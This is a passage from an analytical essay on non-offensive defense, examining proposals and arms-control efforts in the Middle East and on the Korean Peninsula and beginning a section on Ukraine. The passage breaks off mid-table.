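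Møller still saw an opportunity. The Gulf War had removed Iraq from any coalition against Israel and divided the Arab governments. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization had recognized each other in 1993, and military budgets were shrinking. These conditions made non-offensive defense worth trying, but they could all change quickly.

The proposal UNIDIR prepared for its 1994 meeting in Malta was more cautious. Drawing on Europe's experience, it set three conditions for non-offensive defense: the parties should not want to change the political order by force, they should have similar military resources, and the terrain should favor the defender. The second condition came from the worries of small states, since a small neighbor might be alarmed if a big power departed even slightly from a defensive posture. Lehman and colleagues report that at Petra, a group led by UNIDIR's director,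 Sverre Lodgaard, found that the Middle East met none of the three conditions.

The Malta proposal also pointed out that a coup in the region could suddenly turn a friendly government into an enemy. This could be used to argue for or against non-offensive defense. Israel would take a risk if it gave up forces because it trusted Syria's current ruler. But a new Syrian ruler would be less dangerous if he inherited an army that could not invade, because rebuilding it would take longer than a coup.

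### A different defense for each state

Møller judged each possible posture by three tests. It should leave a state's adversaries at least as secure as before, cost no more than the existing forces, and both discourage war and allow the state to survive one. He thought the region's existing offensive strategies failed the first and third tests for every state.

Disengagement, in which both sides keep their most threatening units away from the border, passed all three tests everywhere. Israel had made such arrangements with Egypt and Syria after the 1973 war. Møller gave equally good marks to leaving a deliberate gap in an army's abilities, so that it could defend but not invade. Israel might give up the ability to protect its troops from tanks when they were outside its borders, while the Arab states replaced some strike aircraft and missiles with air-defense missiles. These marks are less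 impressive than they look, because Møller counted only gaps that would not weaken the defense. He didn't explain how Israel could have anti-tank weapons that worked only on its own side of the border.

The other designs depended on geography, so he suggested different ones for different states.

| State | Møller's suggestions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Barriers and minefields along the border, with mobile forces behind them | The pre-1967 border has no strong natural defenses |
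| Egypt | Strongholds, with the Sinai desert as a buffer | The Sinai must stay free of large forces |
| Syria | Defenses in front of Damascus and a demilitarized Golan Heights | The government may not want to arm a large reserve |
| Jordan | Local defense throughout the country, with barriers along the Jordan River | Full coverage would take more than twice its troops |
| Palestinian state | Neutrality, with light forces to block roads and defend its airspace | It would be poor and lie between two stronger states |
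| Lebanon | Political settlement first | Israel and Syria were fighting each other there |

He listed four political options for Lebanon: Israel and Syria could withdraw, they could formally divide the country, Lebanon could join a confederation with its neighbors, or the United Nations could administer it. He thought none of them was satisfactory.

Møller estimated how many troops each country would need for area defense by multiplying its area by the number per square kilometer that Unterseher's study group had proposed for West Germany. Egypt would have needed 3.2 million, more than four times as many as it had, which is why he preferred strongholds there. Israel would have needed only 67,000, about a ninth of what it had. Møller warned that the comparison was unrealistic because nobody needs to defend empty desert. A bigger fault in Israel's case is that the method ignores the size of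 the attacking army, so a small state gets a low estimate even if its neighbors have large armies.

Møller's border defense for Israel was more practical. It would use fences, tank ditches, concrete obstacles, anti-tank mines, and explosive charges on the few roads tanks could take to the center of the country. Since "no linear defence is impenetrable," mobile units would wait behind the barriers to meet any enemy that broke through. They might need new roads along the border to reach the right place in time, which he admitted could be expensive. He thought Israel had been unwise to take down its fences along the Jordan after making peace with Jordan in 1994.

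Such a defense would work best from the high ground of the Golan and the West Bank, which Israel had captured in 1967. Møller thought Israel might be able to reduce or even abandon its offensive ground forces if it defended from there. But keeping the land would not make Israel's neighbors more secure, so this version failed his first test. Withdrawal would satisfy the neighbors but leave Israel defending flatter ground closer to its cities. Møller tried to make up for the lost ground by keeping other armies off it. Syria would get back the whole Golan, with UN troops between the two armies, and Israel would gain inspections and the right to fly over Syria to look for preparations for an attack.

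On the West Bank, a Palestinian state would take the place of the UN troops. It would include Gaza, stay permanently neutral and try to stop anyone from attacking Israel through its land or airspace. Møller called this "Finlandization", after Finland's careful neutrality beside the Soviet Union. Israel would withdraw its army completely, and Jewish settlers and Palestinian civilians would hand in their weapons. He advised against a militia whose members kept their weapons at home, because Palestinian factions might use them against each other.

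The Palestinians, like Israel, needed security. Møller thought they most feared never having a state, and he wanted a Palestinian state to have an army. The Israeli analyst Joseph Alpher had proposed forbidding this army from preparing to resist an Israeli reoccupation, which Møller said went too far. But he thought a Palestinian border defense against Israel would be nearly impossible, because an army weak enough to reassure Israel would be too weak to stop it. Palestinians would therefore have to rely on Israeli restraint or outside help. Møller suggested a regional system of collective security. He saw a small step toward it in the Egyptian and Syrian peacekeeping units formed after the Gulf War, but that plan had already collapsed.

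### The order of concessions and the Israeli bomb

Møller combined these changes in one bargain. Israel would give up land, nuclear weapons and pre-emption, and would limit its tanks and strike aircraft. The Arab states would sign peace treaties, give up chemical weapons, rely more on reserves, open their military exercises to observers and keep only missiles with ranges below about 100 kilometers. He thought aircraft were the greater danger in a surprise attack, so limiting Israeli aircraft in return for limits on Arab missiles was a poor military deal for Israel. But Iraq's missile attacks in 1991 had frightened Israelis enough that they might want it.

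Israel and the Arab governments disagreed about the order of steps toward a settlement. Arab governments wanted Israel to deal with its nuclear weapons and withdraw before they signed a peace treaty. Israel wanted peace first, then withdrawal, and would discuss nuclear weapons only after confidence-building measures and cuts in conventional forces. Møller proposed agreeing on everything at the start and carrying it out in stages, with some benefit for each party at every stage. This doesn't address the difference in how easily each side could go back on its promises. A new Syrian government could end inspections in a day, while Israel could recover the Golan only by fighting for it.

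Møller's goal was mutual defensive superiority, but he admitted that it was much harder to reach when a state had several rivals. Syria would have to be strong enough to hold off Israel or Iraq, yet too weak to conquer Jordan or Lebanon.

Møller saw "no justification whatsoever" for Israel's nuclear weapons. Israel had won its wars without them, and they had not prevented the attack of 1973. They might have encouraged Iraq to fire missiles at Israel in 1991, in the hope that Israeli retaliation would drive Egypt and Syria out of the American-led coalition. They also gave other states a reason to seek nuclear weapons, and a state that suspects its enemy of building a bomb may attack before the bomb is ready, as Israel did in 1981. Møller thought the United States would be unlikely to let an enemy destroy Israel, so Israel could rely on American protection instead.

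The example of 1973 is weaker than it seems, because Egypt and Syria attacked land Israel had occupied in 1967 and may never have meant to destroy Israel. Møller's confidence in Israel's conventional forces also conflicts with the rest of his plan. Israel had won largely by attacking, and he was asking it to give up both nuclear weapons and much of its ability to attack.

Even a small first step, such as the halt to producing material for nuclear weapons discussed in the UNIDIR proposal for Malta, would have been awkward for Israel. In practice, the halt would have applied mainly to Israel's reactor site at Dimona, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons. According to the proposal, if Israel agreed to stop, others would immediately ask what it had been doing between 1963 and 1993.

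Møller also wanted outside powers to limit the weapons they sold to the region. Every exporter would have to take part, because even a single holdout would gain the whole market. An embargo would also hurt Israel, which made many of its own weapons, much less than Syria and Jordan, which had little money or industry. Møller concluded that the buyers would have to agree to the limits too. He suspected that American calls for restraint were partly a way to get rid of competitors.

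### Three replies

Stivachtis, a research fellow at UNIDIR, listed several obstacles to non-offensive defense. A state that adopted it alone would remain exposed to long-range attack and could not send troops to help an ally. Outside powers might protect one state and so make its rivals feel less safe. The region had no clear boundary, since Israel also worried about Iran and Libya, and Syria about Turkey. Many governments were short of money and could not trust their own people. Stivachtis argued that rulers in Syria and Iraq, who stayed in power by force, could hardly organize the whole population for defense.

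Møller's chapter answers some of this. His bargain required both sides to change, so no state would restructure its forces alone. Strongholds and border defenses don't need an armed population, and he had warned against arming the population in divided countries. He had also acknowledged that reserve armies might worry the rulers of Syria and Iraq, but offered no remedy.

Møller's answer on alliances was weaker. Because Israel feared a joint attack, he wanted the Arab states to lack the same military capabilities, so that they could not make up for each other's weaknesses. But this would also prevent them from rescuing each other. He hoped to solve this with collective security, in which each member would supply one part of a joint force that none could use alone. However, a joint force made up only of Arab states would be the coalition that Israel feared, and Israel could join only if most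 of the conflict were already over. Møller also left Iran out of his ratings, although he thought it the state most likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Stivachtis concluded that nobody could take non-offensive defense seriously until all states in the region recognized each other, accepted the existing military order and had enough resources, and all outside powers supported that order. These conditions might be necessary for restructuring whole armies, but they are too strict for limited disengagement. Israel and Syria separated their forces on the Golan in 1974, even though Syria did not recognize Israel and wanted the land back.

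Däniker, a retired Swiss major general, said his army had studied and rejected non-offensive defense in the 1980s. It expected that a Warsaw Pact offensive might cross Switzerland on its way west, and records that became available in East Germany after 1989 confirmed that such plans existed. The Swiss wanted an invader to expect heavy losses and no certainty of getting through, so they kept tanks and combat aircraft and were prepared to fight some distance beyond their borders. Däniker also pointed to Finland, which defended itself admirably against the Soviet Union in 1939–1940 but lost territory because it could not counterattack. He thought Israel would have "long disappeared from the map" without its forward defense.

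He had three objections to the idea for Israel. It needed depth that Israel lacked, it left the defender to suffer all the damage on its own land, and it gave up every means of deterrence. The objection about depth applies to designs that trade space for time, which Møller had ruled out for Israel. The one about deterrence is too sweeping, because an enemy may also hold back if it expects to fail or suffer heavy losses, as the Swiss relied on. But Møller had no good reply to the objection about damage. Even a successful defense at the border could leave Israeli towns in ruins, and a government would find it hard to explain why it had waited to be attacked.

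The Swiss example is also less clear than Däniker suggested. He conceded that Swiss strategy partly matched Møller's definition, and nobody attacked Switzerland, so its experience can't show which part of its defense mattered. At Petra, Lodgaard's group drew the opposite lesson from Europe. According to Lehman and colleagues, the group thought neutral states had practiced non-offensive defense for decades without calling it that, and had done very well despite being much weaker than the blocs.

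Däniker's political objection was that armies now faced ethnic wars, terrorism, organized crime and missiles, none of which non-offensive defense was designed to stop. This is true, but it is a weak argument for tanks, because they don't stop organized crime either. He wanted the region to begin with mutual recognition and openness and to limit weapons later, as Europe had done. Møller also thought the conflict needed a political solution, so they disagreed mainly about how early to change the armies.

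Limone, of Israel's defense ministry, thought a less offensive defense was the only workable option under the political conditions of the time. Smaller, less ready armies and more openness would give Israel more warning, which it needed because its reservists took time to mobilize. These changes would also be easier to reverse than a complete redesign, so each side would risk less by trying them.

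Limone's proposal shares much with Møller's, including lower readiness, inspections and fewer standing troops, but they differ over how much Israel would have to change. Israel already kept most of its soldiers in reserve, and among the states he considered, Møller rated a further cut in readiness as unsafe only for Israel. The Arab armies would therefore have to make most of the cuts in readiness. They would also have to do most of the opening up, since their governments were more secretive. Lehman and colleagues report that one of the Petra groups doubted that talks between officers would achieve much, because the region's armies were reluctant to explain their defense policies even at home. Less offensive defense was the more realistic proposal for Israel, but it left Israel's neighbors exposed to its air force and nuclear weapons.

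### The regional arms control talks

For a few years, governments could discuss such proposals in the working group on Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS), which grew out of the Madrid peace conference of October 1991 and in which Israel met Arab governments. Syria declined to take part, and UNIDIR noted in 1993 that Lebanon, Iran, Iraq and Libya were also missing, so the talks left out several of the states that Israel feared most.

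By the time of the Petra workshop, the ACRS talks were stuck on a dispute between Egypt and Israel over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Delegates at the workshop suggested separating discussion of nuclear weapons from negotiation, so that Israel could talk about them without committing to give them up. They also supported a regional security center in Amman, where officials could compare military doctrines and train inspectors. According to Lehman and colleagues, one group agreed that ACRS "would not die," because its sponsors had invested so much in it. By 1998 Stivachtis was writing of its failure, and the talks never resumed.

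The talks deadlocked partly because only Israel would have had to give up nuclear weapons, which it saw as protection against more numerous enemies. Egypt had already made peace with Israel and had little other reason to accept its nuclear monopoly. The talks never got as far as redesigning armies, so they did not fail because governments had examined non-offensive defense and rejected it. The delegates in Lodgaard's group at Petra thought its usefulness in the Middle East remained unproven except in disengagement zones.

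### Depth and surprise since 2023

On October 7, 2023, fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke through Israel's border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. They had no tanks or aircraft. The attack confirmed Israel's fear of surprise attack over short distances, but it does little to support an offensive posture, because Israel's ability to invade Gaza had not deterred Hamas. The fence had sensors and remote-controlled guns, but Israel had too few troops behind it to provide the mobile reserve that Møller had thought essential. The attack also made the Palestinian state he envisaged much harder for Israelis to accept. Israel is only about 15 kilometers wide at its narrowest point between the West Bank and the sea.

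Depth mattered less in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran, about 1,000 kilometers away. Israel called the attack pre-emptive, but its stated aim of stopping Iran from building nuclear weapons was closer to what Møller defined as preventive war. Iran responded with missiles that hit Israeli cities, while Israeli aircraft did far more military damage in Iran. Border defenses would have protected neither country, and the difference in damage supports Møller's view that aircraft were more important to limit than missiles.

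The disengagement zone on the Golan lasted fifty years. When rebels overthrew Syria's government in December 2024, Israeli troops moved into the zone, and Israeli aircraft destroyed much of what remained of the Syrian armed forces. Israel said it could not know who would control the other side.

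## Korea: a capital within artillery range and a nuclear-armed weaker side

Seoul is only about 40 kilometers from the North Korean border, so South Korea, like Israel, has almost no land it could give up while slowing an invader. In most other ways, Korea resembled the setting for which researchers had designed non-offensive defense more closely than anywhere else outside Europe. Two large armies had faced each other across a fixed line since the Korean War of 1950–1953, and South Korea's planners feared a sudden armored attack. In December 1991 the two governments agreed in principle to eliminate their offensive capabilities. They never started, and North Korea, the poorer of the two, went on to build nuclear weapons.

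### Who was stronger

Rounded estimates from the mid-1990s show each side ahead in different things.

| | North Korea | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 22 million | 45 million |
| Economic output | 1 | About 20 times the North's |
| Active troops | More than 1 million | 650,000, plus 37,000 Americans |
| Tanks | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| Artillery and rocket launchers | 10,000 | 4,500 |

The North kept much of its army near the border, and some of its guns could hit Seoul without moving. The South had newer tanks and aircraft, and its American ally could send far more troops in a war.

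The North had about 1.6 times as many troops as the South. By the inequality used earlier, a wholly defensive South Korean army could stop an all-out invasion if each of its units could hold off 1.6 attacking units. That seems plausible for troops who had spent forty years preparing their positions. Han, Davis and Darilek (2000), in *Time for Conventional Arms Control On the Korean Peninsula*, also thought a full-scale invasion "would be doomed to failure," but they worried that the North might seize or besiege Seoul in a surprise attack and then bargain from strength.

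Han and colleagues accepted that North Korea could reasonably fear American air and missile strikes, but they thought a South Korean invasion was unrealistic, because the United States would hardly ever want one and the South's forces were too closely tied to American command to attempt it alone. The strikes could come from aircraft carriers or distant bases, so rearranging the armies in Korea would not prevent them. Non-offensive defense could therefore do little to protect Pyongyang from American strikes, though it could make Seoul much safer from the North Korean army.

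### Proposals to move or cut the armies

Møller treated Korea as part of a larger region. In *A common security and NOD regime for the Asia-pacific?*, Møller (1997) found that the Asia-Pacific as a whole was not excessively militarized, though northeast Asia was a partial exception. In *Security, Arms Control and Defence Restructuring in East Asia*, Møller (1998) described the two Koreas as the only possible case of an arms race in Asia. Most states in East Asia lacked the forces to invade one another, and Møller wanted them to commit to defensive strategies before that changed, but it was too late for this in Korea, where both armies were already in place.

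Yong-Sup Han, a South Korean defense researcher who wrote the chapter on Korean arms control in Møller's book, had already tested several ways of moving or shrinking those armies. Han (1993), in *Designing and Evaluating Conventional Arms Control Measures*, simulated a one-day surprise attack by the North and measured how far its troops would advance under four kinds of agreement:

- confidence-building measures
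- a zone near the border without major forces, deeper on the northern side
- smaller American–South Korean exercises in return for fewer Northern troops near the border
- troop cuts by North Korea, South Korea and the United States

The unequal zone and one-sided cuts by the North worked best. Han found that confidence-building measures, or a one-sided halt to the exercises, might even make the South less secure. The simulation is useful evidence about how to protect Seoul, but it covered only a Northern attack, so it couldn't show whether any of the measures would make the North safer.

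Han and colleagues later gave figures for the zone, with the North pulling its large forces back 40 to 50 kilometers and the South 20 to 30. An equal withdrawal would have been unfair to the South, because if its army moved back 40 kilometers it would be defending Seoul from inside the city. Northern guns 40 to 50 kilometers behind the border would be 80 to 90 kilometers from central Seoul, beyond the range of the artillery the North had at the time. Inspectors would watch the likely invasion routes, and both sides would agree on "red lines" that large forces must not cross, so the South would have warning if the North moved its guns forward again.

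Han and colleagues wanted both sides to cut their forces below the combined South Korean and American total. They also wanted to freeze defense budgets and discourage modernization that would help large offensives. They were willing to discuss American troops, who might slowly become peacekeepers or be replaced by air and naval forces. But their advice to Seoul, though prudent, gave Pyongyang a good reason to refuse: the South should seek changes from the North that were "more or less irreversible" while avoiding premature irreversible changes of its own.

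Other proposals differed over who should give up more. Wendt (1993), in *U.S. Conventional Arms Control for Korea*, proposed equal ceilings on three important types of equipment. The United States would reduce its own forces in proportion to Northern cuts, down to a minimum that would stay. As in the 1990 European treaty, equal ceilings would require larger cuts from the side with more weapons. In Europe, that side faced a richer opponent of about equal overall strength. In Korea, equal ceilings would have removed the North's main advantage while the South kept its wealth and its ally. Wendt openly worked from American objectives, which included keeping US forces in Korea and being able to reinforce them.

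*Korean arms control*, a Kansas State University study, recommended that the stronger side move first. The United States would withdraw its ground troops and nuclear weapons from the South as goodwill gestures, and the South would then try to persuade the North to cut its surplus offensive weapons, starting with chemical weapons and Scud missiles. The United States did withdraw its nuclear weapons in 1991 but kept its troops there. According to Han and colleagues, the withdrawal prompted talks between the two Koreas that December. At those talks they agreed in principle to keep the peninsula free of nuclear weapons, but the North did not keep the agreement.

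### The 1991 promise to eliminate offensive forces

In December 1991, the two governments signed the Basic Agreement, promising not to use force against each other and to set up a Joint Military Commission to discuss and carry out military steps. According to Han and colleagues, these steps were to include notice and control of large exercises, exchanges of information, and phased arms reductions. The reductions would include "the elimination of weapons of mass destruction and offensive capabilities," with verification.

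Like the mandate for the European talks, this clause singled out the ability to attack. It went further by covering nuclear weapons as well as conventional forces, as Barnaby and Boeker's definition of non-offensive defense does. But the two Koreas had not agreed on what counted as an offensive capability. The South worried most about the tanks and guns near the border, and the North about American forces and their exercises. The United States, which owned much of the offensive power on the southern side, was not a party to the agreement. The commission that would have had to settle these issues never met.

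The governments' offers show how far apart they were.

| | South Korea's offer | North Korea's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Confidence-building first | Arms reductions first |
| Exercises | Notify and observe them | Ban exercises with foreign countries |
| Troops | Discuss cuts later | Reduce in stages to 300,000 and then 100,000 |
| American forces | Not open to discussion | Withdraw in stages as the Koreas cut their armies |
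| Weapons | Eliminate weapons of mass destruction | Cut offensive weapons along with troops and stop importing advanced ones |

If both sides had cut their forces to 100,000 troops, the North would have given up more soldiers than the South. But the South would also have lost its American troops and its access to better foreign weapons, while the North could no longer afford to import many weapons anyway. Han and colleagues called the North's offers "patently one-sided in many respects," though ambitious enough to discuss. The South's offer was also one-sided, because it would have left American forces untouched while the North gave up its weapons of mass destruction.

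The two governments compromised by agreeing to negotiate confidence-building and arms reductions at the same time. Han and colleagues give four reasons nothing followed. The United States became concerned about the North's nuclear program and blocked progress on other weapons. When the North refused to let international inspectors see its nuclear facilities, the United States and South Korea decided to resume Team Spirit, a large annual exercise they had canceled in 1992. The North broke its promises to stop hostile propaganda and secret incursions. It also learned that nuclear weapons could get it direct talks with Washington, so it had less reason to negotiate with Seoul.

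Moon (1997), in *Arms Control and Peace on the Korean Peninsula*, thought the main obstacle to arms control was political. Each government was preoccupied with its own survival and claimed to represent the whole nation, so each treated arms control as a step toward unification on its own terms. Moon wanted both governments to accept that there were two states and to separate arms control from unification. Moon also pointed out that leaving out American troops was impractical because the South did not command them and so could not negotiate cuts to much of the force that the North feared.

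These explanations are compatible. Governments that trusted each other might have got through a dispute over nuclear inspections. But the commission depended on progress in several other disputes, and it had not begun its work when those disputes worsened.

### Why the weaker side chose nuclear weapons

North Korea's nuclear program dates to the 1950s, but its conventional position became much worse around 1990. The Soviet Union recognized South Korea that year, and China did so in 1992. Moon thought Russia would do little beyond its minimum obligations to the North, and that the North was too poor to buy sophisticated weapons. With an economy about one-twentieth the size of the South's, the North had little chance of keeping up in aircraft, sensors and modern armor.

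A defensive posture would have been cheaper for North Korea than matching the South, but it would have left the North vulnerable to attack. North Korea's mountains favor a defender, and its forces could have inflicted heavy losses on an invader. But they could not have stopped American air strikes without modern air defenses, which are expensive. The North would also have had to pull back the guns aimed at Seoul, its best means of discouraging an attack. South Korea could give up some offensive forces and still rely on an ally to retaliate, but the North had no ally it could count on to do the same.

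The North first turned to missiles, as Conetta and colleagues had expected weak states to do. *Asian Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Møller, 2005) reports that it had about 500 short-range missiles and more than 100 that could travel 1,000 kilometers. South Korea had 12, with ranges of up to 250 kilometers. But conventional missiles do limited damage, and the North's artillery could already reach Seoul.

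The nuclear program benefited North Korea even before it produced a bomb. In 1994 the North agreed to freeze its production of plutonium in return for fuel oil and help building two nuclear reactors. The United States also promised to give formal assurances against nuclear attack and to move toward normal relations. This was more than the North had won in two years of talks about conventional weapons.

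SIPRI's *Clearing the path for nuclear disarmament* (2025) explains how that bargain failed. In January 2002, President George W. Bush called North Korea, Iraq and Iran an "axis of evil." Later that year, the United States abandoned the agreement after learning that the North had been secretly enriching uranium, another way to make bomb material. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. North Korean officials have said that the threat of a similar invasion led them to acquire nuclear weapons. The country carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

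On this account, nuclear weapons replaced a conventional defense that North Korea could not afford and an ally it no longer had. The North could use them to threaten American forces and allies directly, so it did not have to stop every aircraft. It also controlled them itself. If it had given them up, it would have had to rely on American promises, much as Ukraine relied on foreign assurances when it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory.

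Møller's view that nuclear weapons make war too dangerous to start, which he calls "existential deterrence," gives some support to this choice. In 2005 he found little evidence that Asian states such as North Korea were impossible to deter. By his definition, even a nuclear-armed North Korea could have a non-offensive posture if it gave up its ability to invade the South. A weak state could plausibly have kept a small nuclear deterrent, pulled its army back and spent the savings on the economy. But North Korea also kept its large army near the border.

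### Were the North's aims ever defensive?

That army is one of the best arguments for the opposing view, that the North wanted nuclear weapons partly to coerce the South. North Korea started the war in 1950, and Han and colleagues described its traditional strategy as surprise attack. A government that wanted only to survive would have had less need for guns near the border once it had nuclear weapons. The secret enrichment also began before the invasion of Iraq, so the invasion cannot explain why the North violated the spirit of the 1994 bargain. North Korean officials have an obvious interest in describing the program as a response to American threats.

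Kim Jong Un, who has led North Korea since 2011, has made the defensive explanation harder to believe. According to SWP, a German research institute, he suggested in a 2022 speech that his nuclear weapons were not only for preventing war. A law adopted that September set out when the North could use them, and SIPRI reads it as allowing a nuclear first strike. In an estimate made public in 2023, American intelligence agencies judged that the North would most likely use its arsenal for coercion and was much less likely to try to seize territory with nuclear backing.

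SIPRI gives a more defensive explanation for the law. South Korea first publicly discussed its "Kill Chain" strategy in 2016, under which it would destroy the North's missiles if it saw clear signs that the North was about to use them. A companion plan is to kill the North's leaders in retaliation for an attack. The United States also said in 2018 that it could strike North Korean missiles before launch. If Kim believes such a strike is coming, he has a reason to fire before he loses his missiles or his life. He also has a reason to build more missiles and make them harder to find. SIPRI estimates that the North has about 50 nuclear weapons.

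Both explanations, fear of the United States and a wish to threaten the South, are probably partly right. Fear explains why the North wanted a weapon that could reach beyond the peninsula, and that fear grew after 2003. It doesn't fully explain the secret program or the army near the border. The North may have begun with a defensive motive and then found that it could also use nuclear weapons to threaten the South. The motive matters less to a South Korean planner than it might seem, because a government that plans to strike first is dangerous even if it acts from fear.

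Nuclear weapons gave North Korea, the weaker side, a way to deter an attack without making either side's posture defensive. Both Koreas now plan to strike first if an attack seems imminent, a posture Møller ranks as moderately offensive. Some South Koreans now argue that their country needs its own nuclear weapons.

### A different kind of trade

By 2020 a proposal for Korea had to account for the North's nuclear weapons. In *A Path to Reductions of Conventional Forces on the Korean Peninsula*, part of a book with Unterseher, Knight (2020) set those weapons aside and applied confidence-building defense to the two armies. He thought smaller conventional forces would eventually be essential for peace or nuclear disarmament. He illustrated how reductions might work but did not recommend particular cuts, which he thought Koreans should choose for themselves.

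South Korea might begin by moving one or two squadrons of fighter aircraft into reserve. The North might reply by moving some of its artillery back 50 to 75 kilometers. The North would then take another step, which the South would be expected to answer, so the two sides would take turns being slightly exposed. After a few dozen exchanges, the governments would negotiate a larger package, with inspections. Knight expected the process to take a decade or two.

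This trade suits Korea better than equal ceilings do, because each side gives up something the other fears. Knight also expected the two countries' forces to differ. The North might need more ground troops because it has a 1,416-kilometer border with China and a 238-kilometer border with the South. South Korea has only one land border and might spend more of its money on its navy. Most proposals of the 1990s, by contrast, ignored the threats either Korea might face from other neighbors.

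A first step that requires little sacrifice reveals little about a government's intentions. Knight relies on the researcher Christopher Lawrence, who argues that states show commitment by making changes that require sacrifice or are hard to reverse. But the South could quickly bring its squadrons back, as Knight admits, and the North could return its guns. Knight replies that the sacrifices add up over many steps, and that small steps limit the damage if one side cheats. This is reasonable, but it requires both governments to continue for years, and South Korea elects a new president every five years, often from a party with a different policy toward the North.

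Moving the artillery would also protect Seoul less now than in the 1990s. It would put most older guns out of range, but the North has since built large rocket launchers that can fire more than 200 kilometers. Knight also estimates that a 40% cut in forces would reduce spending by only 16 to 24%, because restructuring costs money.

### The 2018 military agreement

The two Koreas had by then tried some military restraint. In 2018 South Korean President Moon Jae-in helped arrange the first summit between Kim and President Donald Trump. That September, Moon and Kim met in Pyongyang, where their governments signed a military agreement. Han (2019) lists its main terms in *Conventional Arms Control on the Korean Peninsula*.

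| Subject | Limits on each side |
|---|---|
| Land | No artillery drills or field maneuvers within 5 km of the border |
| Sea | Buffer zones without firing or naval exercises, and covers on coastal guns |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | No flights within 40 km of the border in the east or 20 km in the west |
| Helicopters | No flights within 10 km |
| Drones | No flights within 15 km in the east or 10 km in the west |
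| Balloons | No flights within 25 km |
| Guard posts in the demilitarized zone | 11 closed as a first step toward closing all of them |

Han thinks that nuclear weapons had made Kim confident enough to accept limits near the border, and that Kim also wanted economic help from the South, including the reopening of a joint industrial park. If Han is right, the nuclear program, which had helped to block the 1991 agreement, later made a more limited one easier to reach.

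The agreement tested only a small part of non-offensive defense. It restricted what the armies did near the border, but it did not cut troops or weapons or require the North to move its artillery out of range of Seoul. It also set equal distances for both sides, although the unequal zone had done better in Han's 1993 simulation. South Korean critics objected that equal no-fly zones hurt their side more, because the South and the United States had better surveillance aircraft and relied on air power to offset the North's guns. The zones did reduce surveillance, but satellites and high-flying aircraft could still observe the North from farther away. Closing equal numbers of guard posts also affected the South more, because it had only about 60 and the North had about 160.

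Supporters argued that the agreement made accidental clashes less likely, which was a sensible aim, since Han counts about a dozen military clashes between the Koreas in the 21st century. But Lee and Botto (2020) warned in *Korea Net Assessment 2020* that political leaders' assessments did not match the growing unconventional threats from the North. Both arguments could be true, because fewer border clashes would not stop the North from building missiles.

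Both sides closed their 11 guard posts by November 30, 2018. They made less progress on the parts of the agreement that required regular cooperation. A year later, the promised joint military committee, hotline and inspections still existed only in principle, according to Han. As in 1992, the governments had agreed on a body to manage their military relations and then failed to make it work.

### How the agreement collapsed

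The agreement depended on nuclear talks that soon failed. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Trump reportedly demanded that the North dismantle its whole nuclear program before receiving any sanctions relief. Later that year, American negotiators reportedly asked for a freeze instead and offered to suspend sanctions on textiles and coal for three years. The North rejected this as too little. United Nations sanctions also blocked most joint economic projects, so South Korea could not give the help that Kim seems to have wanted.

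North Korea fired coastal artillery during drills in November 2019, in breach of the agreement, and in June 2020 it blew up the two governments' liaison office. South Korea's defense ministry counted 17 clear violations by the end of 2022, 15 of them that year. In December 2022 the North sent drones across the border, and one reached Seoul. The small number of violations before 2022 suggests that the agreement may have helped keep the border quiet even after the nuclear talks failed. This is weak evidence, because the South's government was also trying hard to avoid confrontation.

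President Yoon Suk-yeol, who took office in 2022, preferred a harder policy. After the North launched a spy satellite in November 2023, his government suspended the no-fly zone. The North then abandoned its own commitments and began rebuilding its guard posts. South Korea suspended the rest of the agreement in June 2024, after the North sent balloons carrying trash across the border.

SIPRI thinks the failure of the American talks probably made the agreement less valuable to both sides. The sequence of events supports this, but it doesn't excuse the North's violations or show that Yoon had to give up the no-fly zone. The North's satellite launch did not breach the border rules, and suspending one part of the agreement gave the North an excuse to leave the rest. The South regained some surveillance flights but lost the limits on the artillery and troops nearest its border.

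The old rules would soon have been useful to both governments. In October 2024, according to SIPRI, South Korea sent a drone to drop leaflets over Pyongyang. The North threatened a "horrible disaster" if more drones came, and the South replied that the North's regime would end if it harmed South Korean citizens. No fighting followed, but the hotlines no longer seemed to be in use, so neither government had a reliable way to explain its actions to the other.

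### Seoul's attempt to restore it

President Lee Jae-myung took office in June 2025 and soon stopped the South's propaganda broadcasts at the border. In August he promised to restore the military agreement step by step, without waiting for the North to do the same. Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior official, dismissed his efforts that month and said the South could not be a diplomatic partner. At an October seminar, described in VCDNP's *Navigating Nuclear Risks on the Korean Peninsula*, Moon Chung-in stressed that Lee also rejected nuclear weapons for the South.

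Kim Jong Un had meanwhile abandoned unification, declaring at the end of 2023 that the Koreas were two hostile states. Moon had also recommended a two-state approach in 1997, but in the hope that mutual recognition would make arms control easier. Moon later wrote in *A New Korean War is Not Imminent* that each side treated the other as its "main enemy." Abandoning unification did not make the North more willing to negotiate, and it may have removed one of its reasons for talking to Seoul.

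The North also needed the South's help less. Since 2024 it has had closer military and economic ties with Russia, which SIPRI thinks may have reduced its interest in talks with the United States. The American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 probably gave Pyongyang another reason to keep its nuclear weapons, since Iran had none. RSIS's *Implications of the Iran War for Security on the Korean Peninsula* judged that the United States was unlikely to attack North Korea next, because it lacked the capacity for two major wars, and called resuming dialogue with the North "essential." Lee can restore some of the limits alone, for example by keeping aircraft and artillery drills away from the border, but only the North can restore the limits on its own guns, and he has little to offer in return while sanctions remain.

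## Ukraine and other Soviet successor states beside Russia

In the early 1990s, Ukraine agreed to give up the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine never adopted non-offensive defense, but its wars with Russia are the best recent evidence on how a weaker state can defend itself against a large neighbor.

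### An army facing the wrong way

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, most of the new states took over the Soviet units on their territory. Ukraine got about 780,000 troops, 6,500 tanks and 1,500 combat aircraft. Soviet planners had positioned these forces for an offensive against NATO, so they had plenty of armor, and most of their bases were in the west and center of the country, far from the Russian border. The Baltic states got almost no heavy weapons, because Russia took the equipment with it when it withdrew its last combat troops in 1993 and 1994.

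In May 1992 eight Soviet successor states divided up the weapons that the 1990 treaty on conventional forces had allowed the Soviet Union to keep west of the Urals.

| Ceiling | Russia | Ukraine | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
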